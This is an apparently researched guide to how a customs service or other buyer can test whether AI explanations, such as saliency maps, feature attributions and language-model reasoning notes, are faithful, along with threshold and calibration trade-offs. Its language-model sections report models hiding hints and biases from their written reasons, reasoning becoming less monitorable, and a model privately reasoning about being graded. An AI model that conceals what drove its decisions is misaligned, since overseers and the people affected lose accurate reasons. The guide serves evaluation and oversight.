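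*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Even Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A method that fails on one collection of images may pass on another, so a buyer should run the check on images from its own work. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both checks to object detectors, which are closer to what a baggage scanner uses.

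An explanation can pass the randomisation test by changing when the model changes, yet still name the wrong inputs. The test is best for rejecting a method early, before the buyer spends time on the other tests.

### Planting a known rule

Nobody has a list of correct explanations to compare with those a real tool gives. A tester can instead build a model whose rule she wrote herself and run the explanation method on it.

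*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a free collection of such models, each of which isolates one kind of behaviour. In one, an input cancels another, as when a normal temperature stops being reassuring because the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In another, a value of zero matters, like a heart rate of 0. Others contain irrelevant inputs, or logical rules in which two conditions must both hold. For most of the models, the tester can calculate the correct share for each input and measure how far the method's answer is from it. When Lee and colleagues ran common methods on the collection, they found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implemented one of them. An explanation can therefore be wrong because of a programming error, which a buyer can catch without using the vendor's model.

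Most of the models in the collection are hand-built because a model trained on artificial data may not learn the rule used to generate the data. If the rule uses only the postcode but the route is correlated with it, a trained model may use the route too, and an explanation that named the route would then be correct.

The customs service could use this test to investigate its 200 shipments. It writes a small decision tree that gives a high score to shipments from ten chosen postcodes and a low score to all others. It then runs the vendor's explanation software on this tree, using real shipments in which routes and postcodes are correlated. Because the tree uses only the postcode, the software should always name the postcode as the reason for a high score. If it names the route for 300 of 1,000 flagged shipments, it shifts credit between correlated fields, which would help explain the earlier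 result. If it always names the postcode, the cause may be the vendor's choice of baseline, or something in the real model that the small tree lacks.

Testers find a flaw more easily when they know it is there. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) guards against this by not telling the auditor that flaws were planted. The researchers planted flaws in models that predict medical outcomes and had a language model look for problems through queries alone. The language model had to report each problem in a form that could be checked, such as the group of patients affected and the size of the error, or the input, cut-off and size of a sudden step in the predictions. A buyer could do the same with its own staff by giving them several test tools, only some of which contain a planted rule, and asking them to write down which input drives each tool's scores.

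*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares attribution methods in controlled tests on artificial and real tabular datasets and finds that none is best under all conditions. It warns against choosing a method by reputation and recommends that software which builds models automatically show users which method it uses and how faithful that method was in tests. A buyer whose tender requires SHAP therefore still has to test whether its explanations match the scoring model.

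### Heat maps for scanners

When a scanner flags a bag, it may show the operator a heat map over the X-ray image. The usual test of faithfulness is to hide the hottest parts of the image first and measure how quickly the model's confidence falls. As with the photos above, the result depends heavily on how the tester hides them.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this on a model that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They hid each scan 5 per cent at a time, in the order given by the heat map, and calculated the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where a lower area means a closer match between the heat map and the model. For comparison, they also hid parts in random order.

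| How they hid parts of the scan | Best method | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Painting them black | 0.346 | 0.355 |
| Painting them white | 0.332 | 0.409 |
| Removing them from the model's internal calculation | 0.336 | 0.512 |

The best heat maps seem hardly better than chance when tested with black paint, but they are clearly better than chance when tested with internal removal. Poolpol and colleagues think the painted patches probably confuse the model so much that their location matters little. The top-ranked method also differed between the two tests, although the leading methods had similar scores. Most of the maps that explained a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their scores ranged widely, so a map that looks right to a radiologist may still explain the model poorly. The experiment covered one task and a model that was right in only 57 per cent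 of test cases, so the ranking of methods may not hold for stronger models.

A buyer with query access can't remove parts of an image from the model's internal calculation, but it can paint over them, as long as it always compares the result with painting over random patches of the same size. If the buyer has a physical scanner, removing the object itself is a better test. For example, if the heat map highlights a metal flask, the tester takes the flask out, scans the bag again and sees whether the alarm stops. The new image is realistic, though the other items may have shifted slightly.

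Vendors may instead report how often the heat falls on the right object. Nishankar and colleagues tested this for 13 methods on eight types of network, using 1,000 photos. A common measure counts a hit if the hottest point lies inside a box drawn around the object. Grad-CAM, one of the methods, scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the networks, but the objects were so large that a random point would have scored 0.61. When the researchers measured the share of total heat inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on those three networks. None of the six methods they checked this way exceeded 0.60 on any network, while a random map would have scored 0.18.

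The results also depended on the network. Grad-CAM was at or near the top on most designs but fell to 0.55 on one of the newer ones, below the level of a random point. The rankings of methods on different networks had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean the order was always the same. If a vendor cites a published study to support its heat maps, the buyer should check whether the study used the same type of network as the vendor's tool.

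A heat map that highlights the object is better evidence that the explanation is plausible than that it is faithful. If the vendor trained its scanner on images in which every test weapon lay in a grey tray, the model might react to the tray, and a faithful map would highlight it. The operator would think the map was broken, when it had revealed a serious fault in the scanner.

A heat map can't highlight a feature that is missing from the image, even when its absence causes the error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch that the researchers had added to the training photos. When a sheep appeared without the patch, the model often called it a cow, and the researchers had to trace the error back to the training images. Similarly, a scanner that depends on grey trays will miss a knife in a blue one,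 and the heat map will not show why. Finding missed weapons requires testing the detection rate under varied conditions.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

A buyer who runs several of these tests may find that an explanation passes one and fails another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight published measures and sort them into three families. Write s(x) for the score of the original case and R for the set of inputs that the explanation names. One measure from each family is:

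- Comprehensiveness: s(x) − s(x without R). A large fall is good, because it means that the score depends on the named inputs.
- Sufficiency: s(x) − s(x with only R). A small fall is good, because it means that the named inputs are enough for the score.
- Infidelity: the average squared difference between the change in the score that the attributions predict and the change that occurs. A small value is good.

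They prove that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a tool scores a shipment 0.80 if either the route or the postcode is suspicious and 0.10 otherwise. Both are suspicious here, and the explanation is "route". Removing the route leaves the score at 0.80, so the explanation fails on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the route also gives 0.80, so it passes on sufficiency. If the tool instead requires both fields to be suspicious, the score drops to 0.10 whether the route is removed or is the only field kept, so the same explanation passes on comprehensiveness and fails on sufficiency.

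According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), four standard tests for heat maps also rank the methods differently in experiments. A deliberately absurd method called Fake-CAM can score higher than the best real ones on existing measures. Nishankar and colleagues found that another measure, faithfulness correlation, did not distinguish between their methods. Its averages all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and differences that large would often occur by chance (p = 0.57). They used 20 repetitions per image instead of the usual 100, so a longer run might separate the methods better.

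Vendors can also report a test that their method passes automatically. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that any complete method, such as SHAP, passes a test of whether its shares add up to the score minus the baseline. A perfect result on such a test doesn't help the buyer tell which reasons are right.

Shanklin and colleagues disagree with researchers who conclude that measures of faithfulness are not ready for practical use. They think the measures conflict because an explanation such as "route" is incomplete. It could mean that the alert depended on the route, that the route was enough to cause it, or that the route had the largest share of the score. Once the explanation's use settles which meaning the reader will take from it, the explanation is definitely either true or false. A buyer then needs a few tests that match that use, and can ignore a general faithfulness score.

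US lenders that refuse credit must send the applicant a notice that accurately states the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a form of Shapley value that compares the applicant with an approved one. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to the short history and the high credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

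The Shapley choice is faithful if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of the score, but poor if the notice should help people find errors. Shanklin and colleagues don't think testing each factor separately solves the problem either. If either of two bad entries is enough for a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so the test would attribute the penalty to neither. They find it easier to choose a comparison, since a refused applicant wants to know how she fell short of approval. That favours comparing her with somebody who only just qualified rather than somebody with an excellent record.

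Their reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it leaves the buyer with a decision that no measurement can make. For the tools in this section, one reasonable way to match tests to uses is this:

| Use of the explanation | What has to be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An officer decides which papers to check | The named field affects this score more than the others | Neutralise named and unnamed fields, singly and in pairs |
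| A shipper corrects an error or plans the next shipment | The stated change would cancel the alert | Resubmit the case with that change |
| An auditor checks for a forbidden input | Inputs missing from the explanation don't affect the score | Neutralise the unnamed inputs; plant a rule that uses the forbidden one |
| A scanner operator decides where to search a bag | The highlighted item caused the alarm | Take the item out and scan again |

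The buyer should choose the tests before the vendor presents any results. With so many tests available, a vendor may well find one that its explanations pass.

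## Testing the written reasons of language models

Suppose a vendor offers the customs service an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads the whole file on a shipment, including invoices, packing lists and letters, and recommends either inspection or release. Under each recommendation it prints a note of three or four sentences giving the reasons.

The model writes the note as it writes any other text, by predicting a likely continuation piece by piece, so the note will be fluent whether or not it is faithful. The note also doesn't give each field a share of the credit that a buyer could compare with changes in a score, and a reason such as "the letters don't fit the invoice" doesn't correspond to any one field. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that the usual tests, which delete the words an explanation names and rerun the model, don't suit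 explanations that models write about themselves. A buyer can still change the input and see whether the recommendation changes, as with scoring models, but then has to read the note to check whether it mentions the change to the input.

A vendor may show three kinds of record and could call any of them "reasoning":

- **Reasoning text**, also called chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer and can draw on when it produces the answer.
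- **A justification**, which the model writes after its answer. It can't have influenced the recommendation, because the recommendation already existed.
- **A step log**, in which the software around the model records searches, documents opened and tools called.

If the language model only writes up a score that another model produced, its written reasons are a post-hoc explanation of that score, and the buyer can test them against the scoring model.

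### The hint experiment

Researchers can't look up the true reason for a model's answer, so they test its written reasons by introducing an influence they know about. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and faithful written reasons should mention the hint.

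*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises earlier tests. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues planted cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, which changed models' answers but did not appear in the reasoning text. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

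Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, most of them current in early 2026. He used 498 questions, and all the hints pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. According to a language model used as a judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords, which is a looser measure.

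| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (judge) | Reasoning mentions it (keywords) | Final answer mentions it (keywords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The last column matters most to a buyer whose officers see only the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B has one of the best records for mentioning the hint in its reasoning text, but its final answers never mentioned it. The buyer therefore has to test the text that will appear on the officer's screen.

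The kind of hint also made a large difference. Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key in 79 per cent of cases, a professor's opinion in 54 per cent, and a claim that they had chosen the same answer before in only 36 per cent. A customs file might well contain a hint like the professor's opinion, such as a remark that a senior officer trusts this shipper. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

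These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher counts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent here and 39 per cent in the 2025 experiment. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. For Qwen3.5-27B, his second scoring method gave 99 per cent and the judge gave 68. A buyer should write down what counts as a mention before reading any notes.

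Newer models will not necessarily do better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so someone reading the reasoning is less likely to catch the model behaving badly.

One remedy is to instruct the model to disclose everything that influenced it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on 11 models. Without the instruction, they mentioned hints in 20.7 per cent of trials, which can't be compared with Young's figure because it includes trials in which the hint changed nothing. With the instruction, the rate rose to 100 per cent, but the models also reported hints in 68.2 per cent of questions that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. Mehta detected reports by keywords that included "hint" and "notice", so some replies that there was no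 hint may have been counted as reports of one. Even so, a customs service that adds such an instruction should check how often the notes disclose influences that don't exist. Telling the models only that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

### Whether an omission makes the reasons false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint experiment doesn't distinguish unfaithful reasons from incomplete ones. A model's calculation involves so many operations that any short text about it must leave things out. They put reasoning that had failed the hint test through other tests, such as replacing the whole text with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the failed texts passed one of these tests, so the text influenced the answer even though it omitted the hint.

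The researchers also sampled many answers to the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90 per cent of the time, while the other two models stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hints were metadata tags or black squares. The experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than most commercial ones, though the researchers report similar findings on larger models.

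The objection is right about what the experiment measures, but it helps a buyer less, because an officer reads one note, not sixteen. If that note leaves out the fact that changed the recommendation, whether because of compression or something worse, she will check the wrong papers.

### A paired-case test for buyers

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) adapted the hint experiment to test decisions. They took applications for jobs, loans and university places, made two versions of each that differed in one attribute, and had seven models decide on both. They reported the attribute as a hidden influence if the decisions that differed between versions favoured one version more often than chance would explain, and the reasoning cited the attribute in no more than 30 per cent of those pairs.

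Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Religion did not appear in its reasoning for either decision. In the rejection, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, but in the approval it judged that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

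To check their method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. The method found 85 per cent of these planted biases.

The customs service can run a simpler version. It picks 400 real files, including plenty of borderline ones, because an obvious case will get the same recommendation whatever the service changes. It copies each file and changes only the name of the shipper's contact person, from one common in country A to one common in country B. It then runs both versions with the same model version, instructions and settings that officers will use. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the service also runs each unchanged file a second time. These results are invented:

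| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| Files whose recommendation changed when nothing else did | 10 of 400 |
| Pairs whose recommendation changed with the name | 36 of 400 |
| Inspection for the country A name only | 30 |
| Inspection for the country B name only | 6 |
| Changed pairs in which either note gave the name as a reason | 4 of 36 |

If the name had no effect, the 36 changes should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would occur by chance about 7 times in 100,000. The country A name raises the inspection rate by (30 − 6) / 400, or 6 percentage points.

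The notes mention the name in 4 of 36 changed pairs, or 11 per cent. Roughly 10 of the changes are probably random, so the notes for those pairs had nothing to mention. Even if all four mentions fall among the other 26 pairs, the rate is only 15 per cent.

The service has two problems. First, the tool responds to a fact it should ignore, which may be reason enough to reject it, however good the notes are. Second, a supervisor who read every note would probably not have noticed the first problem.

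A second run should change a fact that ought to matter, such as removing an export licence. Suppose this changes 150 recommendations, and the notes cite the missing licence in 141 of them, or 94 per cent. The vendor could then truthfully advertise the notes as 94 per cent accurate on this measure, although the same notes nearly always omit the name. Buyers therefore can't use the mention rate for legitimate reasons to estimate the rate for improper ones.

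Several details can spoil the result:

- **The edit may change more than one thing.** A new name can also suggest a different sex or religion. Arcuschin and colleagues' quality check threw out 42 per cent of the attributes they had planned to test, because the edits did not isolate them.
- **Repeating a fact is different from using it.** A note that begins "Shipment from Mr X" hasn't given his name as a reason. Two people should score the notes separately and compare.
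- **Small effects need many pairs.** The hidden influences in the study mostly shifted decisions by 2 to 6 percentage points, and a test on 50 files would miss most of them. If nothing changes in 400 pairs, the service can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.75 per cent for files like these.
- **Testing many facts produces false findings.** With 20 facts and the usual 5 per cent limit, one will look guilty by chance. Dividing the limit by 20 prevents this.
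- **The model may detect that it is being tested.** Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 often reasons about being graded, and that this reasoning is "not always verbalized". The test files should look exactly like ordinary work.

The service should also measure detection and false alarm rates with the notes switched on, because *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that asking a model for an explanation can make its predictions less accurate.

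### Predicting the tool from its reasons

A faithful note should help its reader predict what the tool will do. The easiest test is to hide a recommendation, show someone the note and ask them to guess what the tool recommended. Nearly any competent justification passes, because it supports the hidden recommendation. A harder and more useful test is to ask the reader what the tool will recommend for a similar shipment.

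Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model saw the first model's answer on one patient and predicted its answer on another who differed in at most two features. It made one prediction without the first model's explanation and one with it. The measure is

gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

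If customs officers predict 70 per cent of the assistant's recommendations correctly without the notes and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 30 per cent (0.09 / 0.30), which is the share of the officers' errors that the notes removed.

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predicting models, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The average gain was 43 per cent on diabetes cases but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved the car into the four men.

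Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The gain, roughly a third, fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. It also suggests that about nine-tenths of the gain came from explanations any capable model could have written. A buyer who wants to know how much the tool's own notes add should include this comparison.

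Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that reasoning text, which a model writes before its answer, had no advantage over a justification written afterward. Both helped people and language models predict answers to follow-up questions. Reasoning text raised accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points for the weaker of two model readers and 15 for the stronger, while justifications raised it by 32 and 16. The explanations came from older models, including GPT-4. The gains also varied with how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions, so the customs service should take its similar shipments from real traffic.

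A vendor may offer to read the model's internal activity instead of its words. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that do this. They first collected odd behaviours and found their causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 runs. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in 1 of 30. They then asked another model to predict which edits would change a behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions.

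Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see whether the output changes. A buyer with query access should therefore use paired cases to find out what drives the recommendations, and the prediction test to find out what officers learn from the notes.

### Checking the documents a note cites

Many assistants cite documents to support their reasons, and someone can check these citations without access to the model. For each claim, the checker looks at whether the cited document exists, whether it concerns the subject and whether it supports the claim. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores the last of these as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none.

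Suppose the service checks 200 claims and finds 150 with full support, 30 with partial support and 20 with none. The average score is (150 − 20) / 200 = 0.65, and the share with full support is 75 per cent. The service should report both figures, because an average of 0.65 could also come from 165 fully supported claims and 35 unsupported ones, and unsupported claims do more harm than partially supported ones.

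A working link does not show that the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked reports by 14 language models that search and then write. Their links nearly always led to relevant pages, but the factual accuracy of the citations was the weakest result for every provider. Accuracy fell as the models searched more, even though the links looked as good as before. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects figures from earlier tests. In one, the cited page supported the claim in 78 per cent of cases for OpenAI's research tool and 94 per cent for Claude with search. In another, on 100 tasks taken from real use, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality.

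Even a perfect score here would show only that the claims are true, not that they explain the recommendation. The assistant could correctly cite a real tariff rule to support an inspection it recommended because of a name. The service can test for this by removing the rule from the documents and running the case again.

### Reasoning text as evidence and as a record

Reasoning text is useful even when it is imperfect, because it can point to problems nobody thought to test. Arcuschin and colleagues found that one attribute related to race appeared in 67.5 per cent of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses and 6 per cent of GPT-4.1's. A reviewer of Grok would quickly know what to investigate. On hard problems, a model may also need the text to reach its answer, so a miscopied weight or a wrong sum in the text can cause a mistake. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured would not exist if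 the explanations were unrelated to behaviour.

If a model's written reasons mention a factor, that is a reason to test whether the factor affected the decision, but it doesn't prove that it did. In loan cases, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and only a paired test could show whether that was true. The absence of a mention is even weaker evidence, because models often omit hints that changed their answers. Training can widen the gap between a model's stated reasons and what influenced its answer. According to Young, when Chen and colleagues' models learned to exploit hints for reward, they disclosed this in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

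The customs service should therefore keep the notes but label them as the tool's output. If an officer copies a note into the file as the grounds for an inspection, the service may later give a shipper or a court a reason that had no part in the recommendation. An officer who relies on a reason should check it against the documents and record it as her own.

### What a step log can prove

The software around the model writes the step log, so the entries don't depend on which text the model assigns high probability. A note might read, "The shipper's inspection history shows no earlier violations." If a complete log shows that the assistant never queried the inspection database, and the history wasn't in the original file, the sentence has no basis. The note alone can't reveal this, because it would read the same if the assistant had checked the history.

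A log can also show the order of events. If the assistant submitted "inspect" at 10:02:05 and opened the tariff at 10:02:09, the tariff didn't contribute to the recommendation. The log can show that a search returned nothing, that a database was unavailable, or that the assistant read last year's version of a rule. An auditor can verify these facts against the records of the other systems involved.

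Like the step summaries in the GSA clause, a log doesn't show whether a document the assistant opened affected the recommendation. But the service can use the log to choose which documents to vary. For example, it can replace the retrieved inspection history with one that contains two violations, keep everything else the same, and check over repeated runs whether the recommendation changes.

The software has to produce the log for these tests to work. If the vendor has the model list its own steps instead, that list is generated text, like the note, and the service should compare it with the databases' access records. The log also has to include the retrieved text, because a database entry may change before someone reruns the case.

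## How changing a setting changes errors and workload

An explanation that passes its tests is faithful at the settings used in those tests. Staff may want to change the settings once the tool is in use, and doing so changes both the errors the tool makes and the work it creates. A buyer with the right figures can calculate much of this effect in advance.

### Two thresholds for the customs tool

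The customs tool scores 100,000 shipments a month, and 100 of them hold contraband. Suppose the service has measured the tool's errors at thresholds of 55 and 70:

| | Threshold 55 | Threshold 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Contraband shipments flagged | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless shipments flagged | 4,995 of 99,900 | 999 of 99,900 |
| Total alerts | 5,075 | 1,059 |
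| Share of alerts that are right | 1.6% | 5.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 55 finds 20 more contraband shipments but adds 3,996 needless inspections, about 200 for each extra find. Most alerts are wrong at either threshold because contraband is so rare. Even a 1 per cent false alarm rate produces almost 1,000 false alarms across the 99,900 shipments without contraband.

These figures assume that officers inspect every alert. If they can open only 1,800 containers a month and pick them at random from the 5,075 alerts, they will find about 28 contraband shipments. At a threshold of 70, they could open all 1,059 flagged containers and find 60. Lowering the threshold can therefore reduce the number of finds, unless officers start with the highest scores. If they do, inspection capacity determines which shipments they open, regardless of the threshold.

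### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

Which threshold is better depends on how bad each error is. Let a be the cost of a false alarm, b the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a particular shipment holds contraband. Flagging the shipment costs (1 − p) × a on average, because the inspection is needless if the shipment is harmless. Releasing it costs p × b. Flagging is cheaper when p × b is larger than (1 − p) × a, which rearranges to

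p > a / (a + b)

*Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), gives the same rule. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the tool should raise an alert only when the probability is above 80 per cent.

In customs, by contrast, a miss costs more than a needless inspection. If a needless inspection costs €300 and a miss costs €30,000, the service should flag any shipment whose probability of holding contraband is above 300 / 30,300, or about 1 per cent. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 55 adds the 4,016 shipments that score from 55 to 69. Only 20 of them (0.5 per cent) hold contraband, so 70 is the better choice. If a miss costs €90,000, the limit falls to 0.33 per cent and 55 becomes the better choice. A threshold between the two may be better still, because shipments that score 69 are probably riskier than those that score 55.

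A service that chooses a threshold of 70 over 55 is treating one missed weapon as less serious than 200 needless inspections, even if no one has calculated this. Nobody can measure the harm of a missed weapon exactly, but managers should still state the ratio they are using and defend it. Otherwise, they are accepting whatever ratio the vendor's default threshold implies.

The summary figures in vendors' documents don't help much with this choice. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight. The customs tool is 95 per cent accurate at 55 and 99 per cent accurate at 70, so a buyer comparing accuracy would choose 70 even if every miss cost a million euros. AUC combines results from all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show the errors at the one the buyer will use.

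### Calibration

The cost rule needs a probability, but the customs score is only a position on the vendor's scale. A score is calibrated if about 5 per cent of the cases with a stated probability of 5 per cent are true targets, and the same holds for every other stated probability. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that applying the cost rule to a calibrated score gives the lowest expected cost when the score is the only information the decision-maker has.

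To check calibration, the tester groups past cases by their stated probability and compares each group with what happened. Silva Filho and colleagues show this with 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions (53 per cent) when the forecast was between 40 and 49 per cent, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

Suppose the customs vendor converts its scores into probabilities, and the service compares them with the contents of the shipments:

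| Score | Shipments | Contraband | Actual share | Vendor's average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 100 | 1,059 | 60 | 5.7% | 12% |
| 55 to 69 | 4,016 | 20 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0 to 54 | 94,925 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

In the top band, the vendor's probability is about twice the actual rate. An officer who reads "12 per cent" will expect a find in about one container in eight, but only 5.7 per cent, or about one in eighteen, will contain one. The error hardly affects the choice of threshold, because both figures are well above the 1 per cent limit. Flores and colleagues make the general point that a score can be good enough if it is accurate around the cut-off, even if it is wrong elsewhere. But a buyer who wants to move the threshold needs a score calibrated across the whole range of cut-offs it might use.

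A real check would use more than three bands, each with enough cases to estimate reliably what share of its shipments contain contraband. The bottom band is the hardest to check, because the service normally learns what is in a shipment only by opening it. In this example, about 1 in 5,000 shipments scoring below 55 contains contraband, so officers who opened 1,000 of them at random would usually find none. The table above therefore relies on information that few buyers have, and a vendor that reports a detection rate should explain how it found out about the misses.

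Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. A tool that gave every shipment a probability of 0.1 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose a container. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) also stresses that calibration concerns averages. A band with a correct average of 0.5 per cent could contain some shipments at 1 per cent and an equal number at zero.

If the scores are badly calibrated, the vendor can correct them by fitting a curve to cases it did not use for training. The buyer can also use its own records to find the threshold with the lowest total cost, but it has to repeat the search whenever the costs or the base rate change.

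A calibrated score can be badly wrong when the base rate differs from that in the data used to calibrate it. Flores and colleagues note that developers often train medical models on data with a more even mix of sick and healthy patients than a clinic sees. Suppose the customs vendor trained and calibrated its model on data in which half of the shipments held contraband. A stated probability of 80 per cent equals odds of 4 to 1. At the port, the odds before looking at any field are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4 per cent. This assumes that contraband shipments look the same in the vendor's data as at the port, which may not hold if smugglers there use other routes.

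### Two groups under one threshold

A single threshold treats every score alike, but it can still give groups of honest shippers very different false alarm rates. Suppose two districts each send 10,000 harmless shipments:

| Threshold | False alarms, district A | False alarms, district B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 420 (4.2%) | 880 (8.8%) | 4.6 points |
| 70 | 150 (1.5%) | 180 (1.8%) | 0.3 points |
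| 85 | 20 (0.2%) | 100 (1.0%) | 0.8 points |

Raising the threshold from 55 to 70 nearly closes the gap, because many of district B's harmless shipments score between 55 and 69. Raising it to 85 widens the gap again, because district B also has 100 harmless shipments with very high scores, perhaps from a chemical plant whose imports look suspicious. Nobody could predict either change from the overall false alarm rate.

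Face recognition provides the best public measurements. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) uses recordings of 401 volunteers who walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022. In National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers compared these recordings with a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photos:

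| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate, all volunteers | Black volunteers | White volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1.71% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.18% | 0.00% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The gap shrinks as the threshold rises. The differences between groups were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below but not at 55, where the laboratory classed the tool as equitable for watchlists of 18,000 or fewer. But the test produced only seven false alarms at 55, from three people, which is too few to rule out a gap. At 63 there were no false alarms in roughly 4,000 walks, but even if the walks were independent of one another, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.075 per cent.

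Setting a facial recognition threshold too low or too high can open gaps between groups, but the type of error and the groups affected differ. National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers a tool for searching still photos, which made no errors at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981. At 2,010, the false alarm rate was 8.2 per cent for people in their twenties and 2.8 per cent for those aged 42 or over. At 7,727, the tool recognised 97.4 per cent of Asian volunteers but 92.5 per cent of Black volunteers. The photos were mostly of good quality, so the range without errors would probably be narrower for blurred camera footage.

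### Why 0.6 from one vendor is not 0.6 from another

The thresholds in these tests are on unrelated scales. NIST's annex on score magnitudes in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) warns that each algorithm has its own scoring scale, so scores can't be compared across algorithms. In its charts, some algorithms typically give scores below 1, while another gives scores above 7,500. A 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes thresholds as values between 0 and 1, which is true of some police tools but not Corsight's or Idemia's.

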